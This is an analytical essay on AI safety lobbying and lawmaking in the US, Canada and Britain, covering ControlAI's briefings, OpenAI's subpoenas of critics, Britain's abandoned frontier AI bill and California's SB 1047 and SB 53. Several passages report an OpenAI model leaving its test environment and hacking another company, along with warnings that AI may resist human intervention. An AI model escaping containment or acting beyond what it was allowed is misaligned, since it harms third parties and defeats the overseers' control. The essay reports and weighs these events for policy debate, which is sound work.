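Officials who haven't made up their minds can be persuaded by either side. In 2024 POLITICO reported that a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, and joined by Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, was telling lawmakers that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger. It also argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. According to POLITICO, key lawmakers had already toned down their warnings. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House AI task force, had talked with IBM and its allies for months. He called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and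 said the technology's dangers did not include "an army of evil robots". His Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, had declared himself "freaked out" by frontier AI a year earlier. He had also signed a statement on extinction risk, and lgonza and the co-author note that he was the only sitting legislator in the world to have done so when ControlAI began. But in 2024 he told POLITICO that he would need to know "what is the threat or the harm" before he legislated.

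Both men sound different in 2026. On 23 July, Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Lieu said in a statement that such systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Lieu will soon chair the House Democratic Caucus and is preparing another AI safety bill. Also on 23 July, Obernolte proposed a bill with independent audits and incident reports that he said would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

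If lobbyists did make Lieu and Obernolte sceptical, the effect lasted about two years. POLITICO showed that industry lobbying and congressional doubt grew at the same time, but not that one caused the other. In 2024, Lieu said he was sceptical because nobody had shown him a specific harm. One came to light the week before he introduced his bill, when an OpenAI model was found to have left its test environment and hacked another company. Obernolte's position has changed less than his language suggests. He opposed licences in 2024, and the summary of his 2026 bill doesn't include any. The bill would also replace differing state rules with one national standard, as developers have long asked.

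### ControlAI in Washington and Ottawa

ControlAI has expanded its briefings to North America. Its small US team met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months, according to lgonza and a co-author. ControlAI publishes how many supporters it has in Britain and Canada but not in Congress, so outsiders can't compare the American results with the British ones.

In Canada, one employee has done most of ControlAI's work. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) describes more than 200 briefings since July 2025. They reached over 135 lawmakers, nearly a third of the Canadian Parliament, and more than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the campaign. That is a lower proportion than in Britain, but the request is much bigger. The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for the country to negotiate an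 international agreement to "prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". Martin Champoux signed for all the Bloc Québécois MPs, so the total depends on whether ControlAI counts only him or all of his party's MPs.

According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the Canadian campaign also led to parliamentary hearings. The witnesses it names include two ControlAI staff and the heads of other groups that warn of extinction. Critics of the US Senate's hearings complained that industry witnesses were given too much speaking time, and a committee that heard only from the witnesses named here would have the opposite problem.

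### Why some lawmakers believe it

Well-known names seem to help more than any argument. García Martínez recalls lawmakers reading the list of signatories and remarking on Bill Gates. A busy MP can't assess research on neural networks, but she can see that Hinton and Bengio are eminent and that Hinton left Google to speak freely. This is a reasonable shortcut, though it shows only that some leading scientists are worried, not that most are or that they can forecast well. Government endorsement helps too. García Martínez quotes Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, saying in early 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

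Developers' own warnings are striking because a company rarely says that its product might kill everyone, but some parliamentarians reply that chief executives exaggerate AI's power to attract investors. García Martínez answers that scientists with no company to promote say the same, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. Her answer is fairly convincing about motives, but it doesn't show that the employees are right, since people who choose to work on AI safety were probably worried before they joined. Still, lawmakers do listen to insiders. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that several members of Congress called for new rules in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher went public with fears that AI would escape human control.

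Concrete requests also matter. One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", so she now explains the next steps earlier. Orpheus drew the same lesson from the aides who wanted a draft bill.

Staffers' own experience with chatbots could make them harder to persuade. One told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and not very good ones. She found that view fairly common in early 2025. She jokes that a robot doing a backflip conveys more than a polished pitch. Her best evidence at the time came from laboratory tests, whereas a campaigner today can point to OpenAI's escaped model.

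Other lawmakers accepted the danger but thought nothing would help. They asked how governments that can't get suicide videos off the internet could manage something this powerful. García Martínez replies that this is why governments should act before companies release the technology. That explains why acting early is better than acting late, but not why an early law would work. The point about few companies and huge training runs is a better reply, because a regulator could watch a dozen developers more easily than billions of posts.

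One parliamentarian was calm for a different reason and told García Martínez that a company's board would stop any AI system that posed unacceptable risks. She asks people who say this whether boards always prevent harm, and most admit that they don't.

### Criticism of risk advocates

The most common charge is that a few rich people are buying influence. POLITICO reported in 2023 that a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute. In Britain, The Guardian named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, as a supporter of ControlAI's campaign.

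The charge deserves more attention when it is made about fellows than about campaigners. An MP knows that García Martínez works for ControlAI and can discount what she says, but a member of Congress may treat a fellow's memo as neutral work by her own staff. Defenders can reply that scientific societies have paid for congressional fellows since the 1970s, that fellows answer to the office, not the funder, and that offices would otherwise rely even more on company lobbyists. They can also fairly complain that critics treat philanthropy as sinister and corporate lobbying as normal, although companies spend far more. Still, a philanthropist's aims for an AI bill are harder to guess than Meta's. Offices could reduce the problem by publishing who pays each fellow and keeping fellows away from bills their funders lobby on.

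Another criticism is that the warnings are speculative. Nobody has built a superintelligent system, so any claim about how one would behave is a forecast. Lieu's question in 2024 was fair, and recent events resolve only part of it. OpenAI's model left its test environment and attacked another company, but its instructions for the test were to look for advanced ways of breaking into computers, as Roll Call reported. The incident shows that a developer can lose control of a model for a while, which is a good reason to require incident reports and a means of shutting systems down. It is much weaker evidence about whether a future system could overpower a government.

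Campaigners on present harms worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting, through fake sexual images or biased decisions about benefits. This could happen, because parliamentary time is scarce. But the briefings suggest that lawmakers' interest in either concern can lead them to the other. García Martínez says that the spread of sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was good enough and to try to understand AI better. Congressional aides asked Orpheus about deepfakes in meetings about extinction. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk didn't make people less worried about immediate harms. The experiments tested the public, not legislators, who have to choose which bills get a hearing.

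Risk advocates also sometimes exaggerate. ControlAI says on its website that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The experts signed a weaker statement, which said that reducing the risk should be a priority "alongside" other large risks, including nuclear war. Two risks can both be priorities without being equally likely or equally bad. The website also says that no method exists to control superintelligent AI, which fairly describes current research. García Martínez goes further and writes that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably", which nobody has shown.

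Playing down the danger also has a drawback. Orpheus rarely dwelt on loss of control with congressional staff, listing it among other threats, and later regretted this. Aides who hear only the mild version can't give informed support to a strong policy. García Martínez advises campaigners to tell every party the same thing and to say how sure they are of each claim. ControlAI's website would be more convincing if it included the group's level of confidence in each claim.

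### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, on several nonprofits that had criticised it. Encode, which had three employees and was one of the sponsors of California's SB 53, received one, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received another addressed to him personally (Krietzberg 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *OpenAI #15*, a commentary by thezvi that is hostile to the company, quotes a post in which Calvin said OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53. Calvin kept quiet about the subpoena until the governor had signed the bill, so as not to distract from it.

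Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. He learned that OpenAI had subpoenaed him when his roommate messaged him that a man was at the door with legal papers, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). Johnston said that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about its restructuring. *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Fortune, 2025) quotes a post in which he wrote that if the company had simply asked whether Elon Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish".

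OpenAI was defending a lawsuit in which Musk challenged its conversion into a more conventional company. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding or coordinating its critics. He added that sending subpoenas through a sheriff was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards (The Decoder, *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*).

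Part of this explanation is reasonable. Musk owns a rival AI company, and if he had secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, that might have mattered in court. Encode had also filed a brief supporting his side. But at least seven nonprofits say they received subpoenas, and six had no part in the lawsuit, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation all deny taking Musk's money. The request about SB 53 is the hardest to defend, because a California bill on safety frameworks had little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. Asking only about funding from Musk and contact with him would have answered Kwon's question.

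The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, and nobody has shown that OpenAI meant to frighten its critics, but the subpoenas could still harm them. Johnston had to deal with the demand alone, while OpenAI has a legal department. He said insurers then refused to insure the Midas Project because of the news coverage, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. A group that can't get insurance may have to close or choose safer subjects. Lawmakers also have a reason to care about the demand for names, because a whistleblower who expects a company to obtain her messages is less likely to write to a campaigner or a congressional office.

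## Why has Britain not passed the frontier AI law it promised?

Labour won the July 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had changed prime minister and still had not published a bill. The best-documented reason is that ministers put growth and investment first. Their wish to stay close to the Trump administration also mattered, at least in 2025. The evidence that lobbying stopped the bill is mostly indirect.

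### How the promise faded

The promise had weakened within two weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out its plans for the session, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not announce an AI bill. Nine days later Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation", as quoted in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025).

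In November 2024 Kyle said the short bill he planned would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give what is now the AI Security Institute more independence from ministers. According to The Guardian, companies would have had to give the institute their models for testing. That requirement would have been stricter than California's SB 53, which doesn't make developers submit a model to anyone. Ministers never published a draft, so outsiders can't tell what would have happened to a model that failed.

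In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. A witness told Parliament's human rights committee that the consultation was rumoured to have been delayed again. The witness also said the government had described the bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would have left out the systems people were already using.

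Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, after what City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* called "a year of drift". In November a minister told the Lords that she could not confirm the timing of any bill, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In early December Kendall all but confirmed that there would be no bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), which cited Politico.

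The government then settled on the explanation that data protection, competition and equality law already apply to AI, and that existing regulators should oversee most systems "at the point of use", according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. For example, the medicines regulator handles AI in medicine and the financial regulator handles AI in banks. The government promised to do more if evidence showed it was necessary. In January 2026 it asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. The King's Speech in May contained no AI bill, but included a bill to let companies try out new products under relaxed rules.

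Regulating at the point of use makes sense for most AI. A hospital regulator knows more about misdiagnosis than a new AI agency would. But the manifesto promise concerned the models themselves, and a model that escapes from a developer's test environment can do damage before any hospital or bank has used it. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer and ControlAI supporter, said in a debate on 4 June 2026 that the government's approach left a major gap because some serious risks arise during development (Hansard, 2026).

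Near the end of that debate Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd, why the government had changed its mind. She replied that AI has many applications and that regulators understand their own sectors. Both things were just as true in July 2024, so they don't explain the change. In fairness to her, Harper had described the abandoned promise as one to legislate across all sectors, and her answer fits that description better than the much narrower promise Labour had made.

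### What peers and backbenchers tried

Peers had already tried to put legal duties on AI companies. In spring 2025, led by Baroness Kidron, they repeatedly amended a data bill to make them disclose which copyrighted works they had trained on. The Commons, where the government has a large majority, removed the duty each time, and the bill became law in June without it. The amendments were about paying artists and publishers, not about catastrophic risk, but they showed that the government would take several defeats in the Lords rather than accept a new duty on developers.

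In January 2026 the Lords debated superintelligence. Such debates oblige a minister to reply but don't change the law. In March ControlAI went further and promoted an amendment containing its proposed emergency power to shut down data centres. The obvious place for such a power is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which brings data centres under new security rules. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) summarised that bill on 30 November, listing tougher fines and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but no shutdown power.

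A shutdown power would also have had limited reach. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in July that the United States has 75% of the world's data centre capacity and that Britain "barely features", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). A British minister could shut down a dangerous system running in Britain but not one running in the United States. The power might still be worth having for systems in Britain, and it would cost developers nothing until a minister used it.

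The AI Security Institute is only a unit within a government department. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, pointed out that a future government could close it or give it other work overnight. His private member's bill would have made it an independent statutory body that tests advanced systems before and after release and advises Parliament as well as ministers. The bill wasn't drawn in the ballot that allocates debating time, so it did not progress. It would have been an easier first step than a duty on companies, because it would mainly have regulated the government. But it would not have given the institute the power to compel companies to cooperate, a gap that a peer raised on 16 July in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

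Alex Sobel's bill of September 2026 went furthest. Stan reports that it would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" in Britain. Its supporters saw it as a first step towards a treaty, and their letter asked Burnham to build "a coalition of the willing". The government said on the day Sobel introduced the bill that it was not the "right approach", but Figueiredo reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security (*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

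The Commons set the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November. A bill introduced this way has to wait behind other private members' bills on the few Fridays reserved for them, and if time runs out, one MP can block it by shouting "object". Without government support it had almost no chance of passing. Although Britain has few data centres, the bill could have affected the work of one of the world's leading laboratories, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

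The advocates of regulation also disagreed with one another. In the June debate, Lord Holmes of Richmond wanted one law for AI across the whole economy, Watson wanted binding rules for the most powerful models, and Harper wanted a short bill telling existing regulators to follow common principles. Baroness Harding asked for a commission like the one that prepared Britain's laws on embryo research in the 1980s, and warned against "a hurried piece of emergency legislation". A minister can satisfy at most one or two of these four requests, and can reasonably say that Parliament hasn't agreed on what it wants. But the government had already made its choice in its manifesto, so the disagreement doesn't excuse it from choosing.

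### Growth and investment

On 3 December 2025 Kendall told MPs that growth was her "No. 1 priority", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025). Her second priority was better public services, and her third combined children's safety online with skills for work. She did not list catastrophic risk. Asked how she would measure success, she said "Follow the money" and pointed out that British AI and technology had attracted more venture capital that year than France, Germany and Switzerland combined.

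Narayan spoke similarly seven months later. He said one of his first acts in the job was to negotiate for 100,000 advanced chips. He also said the government's AI growth zones, where data centres get faster planning approval, had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment. Ministers who need that money have a reason to avoid annoying the companies that supply it, even if no company has complained. Crenson's study of US Steel in Gary described this kind of influence.

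The fear of losing investment may be exaggerated. If a testing duty covered every frontier model on sale in Britain, a developer couldn't avoid it by building its data centre in France. It could keep its best models off the British market, which would hurt British businesses, but it would lose customers too. Ministers have not published any estimate of how much investment Britain would lose under a testing law, although the case for delay depends heavily on that figure.

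There is also a respectable argument for light regulation in Britain. Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the June debate that AI is a "winner-takes-all world" in which a country that restricts itself could end up at the mercy of others. Lord Young of Acton made the familiar point that compliance costs favour big companies over new ones, but Labour had promised a law that would cover only a handful of developers.

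### Staying close to Washington

The Guardian's reports are the best evidence that American policy delayed the bill in 2025, and they fit the government's public actions. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris. That September the two governments signed a technology agreement, announced alongside £31 billion of investment by American companies. Campaigners quoted in TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) argued that American resistance to strong rules was quietly shaping British policy. The Guardian's reports rely on anonymous briefings, which are weaker evidence than a minister's letter, but a government would be unlikely to put this motive in writing.

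Britain also depends on American goodwill for its safety work. Tarassenko said the AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model for safety testing. Losing such access would matter, because the institute has tested more than 30 models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened their safeguards after its findings. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, said in July that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models. A mandatory testing law might strain this relationship, but it would also give the institute a right to test models it now tests only by invitation.

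Events in June 2026 suggest that alignment with Washington is not the whole explanation. Two days before the Lords debate, President Trump created a federal process for reviewing powerful new models before release. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, described it as compulsory, while Lord Taylor of Warwick treated it as voluntary. Either way, a British testing law would no longer have differed greatly from US policy. Baroness Lloyd still offered no bill, so by then the government seems to have had its own reasons for not wanting one.

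### The dispute over copyright

Copyright explains some of the delay. Once Kyle decided to combine rules on frontier models with rules on copyright, a narrow safety bill had to wait for a settlement between technology companies and the creative industries. There was still no settlement in July 2026, when the government told the Lords that neither side had supported its earlier copyright proposals and that it would work on a new plan "over the summer and beyond". But ministers chose to combine the two subjects and could have separated them at any time.

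Narayan later used copyright as an argument against legislating. At Labour's 2026 conference he said that British copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country, and that Britain lacked the infrastructure anyway, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) put the copyright claim to John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers may train any model if they buy licences for the protected works they copy. Without a licence, they may be sued by the owners but are unlikely to have committed a crime.

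Copyright law has another weakness, which is that a developer can train a model abroad and then sell it to British customers. In the case that came closest to testing the law, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, partly for copying its photographs during training. Getty dropped that claim because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain. Even if Narayan were right about training, copyright would do nothing to make a model trained abroad safe, whereas Kyle's proposed testing duty could have covered it.

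### Did lobbying stop the bill?

Developers had the opportunity to influence ministers, since industry met technology ministers far more often than its critics did. But no published document shows a developer asking ministers to drop the bill, or ministers dropping it for that reason. The case therefore fails Carpenter's test for capture. That test is hard to meet for an unpublished bill, because researchers cannot compare each version with the amendments that companies requested, as they can in California.

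Companies' voluntary cooperation could also have made a law look unnecessary. In the June debate, Young cited Anthropic's decision to let the institute test Mythos as proof that companies have "a commercial incentive to prioritise safety". Watson drew the opposite lesson, because Anthropic had held Mythos back from the public but a more reckless company might not. Yew and Judge predicted that safety work would weaken the case for binding rules. Young's argument is a clear example, though it doesn't show that Anthropic cooperated for that purpose.

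Lobbying and the pursuit of investment are also hard to separate. When a company discusses a new data centre with a minister, both know the company prefers some laws to others, and neither has to mention it. If ministers dropped the bill to attract investment, developers benefited from their economic importance whether or not they lobbied.

### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

The appointment of Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to advise the government on AI made MPs more worried about the industry's influence. He helped organise Britain's 2023 AI safety summit under Rishi Sunak and later advised Keir Starmer. He also wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which praised Britain's light approach to regulation. Ministers still cite the plan when explaining why they are strengthening existing regulators.

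By early September 2026 Clifford had accepted what the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) calls "a global lobbying role with Anthropic". He intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan dated 4 September. She asked for a reply by 18 September explaining what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

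Her concern about ARIA is well founded. The agency has £1.2 billion to spend over four years, and the technology department's top official had told the same committee that he did not try to second-guess its investments. Because the department leaves so much to ARIA, the independence of the agency's chair matters more. Clifford could stay out of decisions that affect Anthropic, but if much of ARIA's research involves AI, there might be many such decisions.

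The bill stalled more than a year before the appointment, so the appointment can't explain the delay. Anthropic gains someone who knows how the government makes AI policy and whom to call. That doesn't mean Clifford will lobby against regulation, since Anthropic supports stricter rules than most of its rivals.

### Burnham puts the world first

Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026 and gave the AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings. At first the policy hardly changed. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but within weeks he rejected the idea of a bill for its own sake. When Lord Goldsmith asked what talks the government was holding on superintelligence, the government's answer, recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), again described regulation at the point of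 use.

Burnham was bolder abroad. He told the United Nations in September that Britain would be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, hours after Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. But Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory steps before release, Wingate reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (2026).

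Pressure for a British law grew that autumn. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, with stronger independent oversight and duties proportionate to the risk a system poses. In its reply on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators.

Ten days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute had told him the day before, with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham also said that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to Britain's cyber security centre in November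 than in the previous six months combined.

His answer was a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will agree at their summit in November 2027. It has four principles:

1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.
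4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. He told the committee that some people in the laboratories had said "intervention is needed" because even they were worried about the pace. Developers' access to the prime minister thus seems to have encouraged him to act, rather than helped them block rules. It also let them comment on his ideas before Parliament heard them.

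When asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit, and that the cyber security bill did not fully deal with AI. He gave no timetable for a British law.

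There is a good case for this order. The strongest developers are mostly American or Chinese, a British law would reach only part of what they do, and companies would find one set of standards easier to follow than twenty. But the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, whose president had just said he would resist. The four principles don't require Britain to wait. Next year Parliament could require developers to report serious incidents, then adjust the details if the G20 agreed on something different. As the government describes it, the cyber security bill would make a data centre report a serious attack within 24 hours but would put no equivalent duty on the developer whose model carried it out.

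Byrne gave the committee a reason to doubt that voluntary openness would be enough. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good security reasons for redacting evidence, but under a voluntary scheme the company itself judges whether they are good enough.

Waiting also leaves less time to keep the manifesto promise. Parliament must dissolve by July 2029, so if ministers wait for the summit, they will have about 20 months to consult on a bill, draft it and get it through both Houses.

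## Did lobbying weaken the state laws on frontier AI?

American states publish each version of a bill, which Labour never did with its own, and many of the letters about state bills also become public. Readers can therefore check whether a lobbyist asked for a change before legislators made it, and consider whether expert advice, a governor's views or bad drafting explains the change better. The evidence that lobbying weakened the law is strong in California. New York's law also became weaker, but the evidence about why is less strong. Illinois then passed an audit requirement that legislators in California and New York had dropped.

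### California's first bill

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to judge for themselves, before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that it would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that caused mass casualties. If they could, they would certify this under penalty of perjury. If they couldn't, they had to put safeguards in place, including a way to shut the model down, and could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance, review developers' yearly certificates and charge them fees.

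On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it opposed the bill but would support it if legislators made all the changes listed in the letter. It argued that the science of AI safety was too new for a state to prescribe safety practices. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company wanted a law based on deterrence. Each developer would write and publish its own safety plan, and before any harm occurred, the state could act only against missing plans, false statements and imminent danger. If a catastrophe happened, a developer with a poor plan would be more likely to be liable.

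Wiener announced a large set of amendments on 15 August. The table compares nine of Anthropic's requests with the bill that both houses passed two weeks later, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to an existing agency under a nine-member board |
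| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger, but kept court orders |
| Judge a developer's care partly by the quality of its safety plan | Agreed |
| Have developers publish a redacted plan | Agreed |
| Remove references to perjury | Agreed |
| Remove a duty to charge all customers uniform prices | Agreed |
| Remove a duty on cloud companies to check large customers | Refused |
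| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Refused |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Refused, apart from lighter procedures for contractors |

Anthropic got four of the nine changes it sought in full and two in part. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar assessment on 21 August, when he told the governor that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs (Anthropic (2024)).

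This is strong evidence that lobbying changed the text. The requests were specific and came before the amendments, and Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, quotes Wiener's statement that he had accepted some of them. Other companies also asked for changes. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for one of the bill's sponsors and whom OpenAI later subpoenaed, listed the amendments and the reasons for them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He attributed the removal of uniform pricing to start-ups and larger companies, and the removal of the Frontier Model Division to people worried about bureaucracy.

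It is less clear that the changes weakened the bill overall. Uniform prices had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The original text also expected developers to specify their safety tests before training, when they couldn't yet know what the model would be able to do. The final version still had them record the tests, but before release, which made the duty easier to meet.

The limit on penalties was a real concession, and in one respect it went further than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic would have let the state punish a developer for failing to publish a plan. Under the final bill, a developer that published nothing could face a court order, but no civil penalty unless its failure caused harm or imminent danger.

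Legislators also made SB 1047 stricter in places. The February text left outside audits to the developer's judgement. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed compulsory audits from 2028, and the final bill required them every year from 2026. The August amendments added binding rules for auditors and penalties for any who knowingly misrepresented their findings. The final bill relied less on punishment before a disaster and more on outside checks than the earlier text had.

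### The veto

The amendments didn't satisfy most of the industry. Ghaffary (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* that OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the congressman Ro Khanna and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco. Elon Musk supported it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, told lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist" and endanger the open models that start-ups use. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against the bill. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress from California thanked the legislature for the amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

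Legislators passed the bill anyway. The Assembly voted 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. That was five votes short of the number needed to override a veto. The Senate approved the final text 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill.

In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the claim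 that the state had no role.

Several trade associations had made the same point about small developers. When they wrote to Wiener a year later, they said this had also been their position on SB 1047. Newsom could have got the argument from them, from academics or from his own staff, since it is an obvious objection to any threshold based on computing power.

Newsom's later decisions make it hard to accept his objection about small, dangerous models as the main reason for the veto. The law he signed in 2025 uses the same compute threshold as the vetoed bill and puts its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it is at least as open to that objection. The two bills differ much more in the duties they impose. Newsom may have disliked the strict duties, as the companies did, or he may have come to accept a size threshold once the duties were light. Both explanations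 are consistent with successful lobbying, but also with a governor who wanted to protect his state's most valuable industry without being prompted. The evidence that lobbying caused the veto is therefore weak, even though the lobbying was heavy and the opponents won.

### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. The group's June 2025 report favoured openness about safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation of models. Wiener used it as the basis of SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

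The table compares the main duties in the three texts. In the first version of SB 1047, only developers that couldn't certify that a model was safe had to write a plan, be able to shut the model down and hold it back if it was risky.

| Duty | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety plan | Yes, with "reasonable assurance" of safety | Yes, with reasonable care | Kept, with no set standard |
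| Don't train a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Dropped | Dropped |
| Don't release such a model | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | No | From 2026 | Dropped |
| Report safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Kept, usually within 15 days |
| Check large customers (cloud companies) | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
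| Publish a report with each new model | No | No | Added |
| Send the state summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No | No | Added, usually every three months |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 would let a developer release a model that failed its own safety tests, if the developer's published plan allowed this. The maximum penalty for a first violation also fell, from $100 million to $1 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, although the smaller fine can apply before anyone is hurt.

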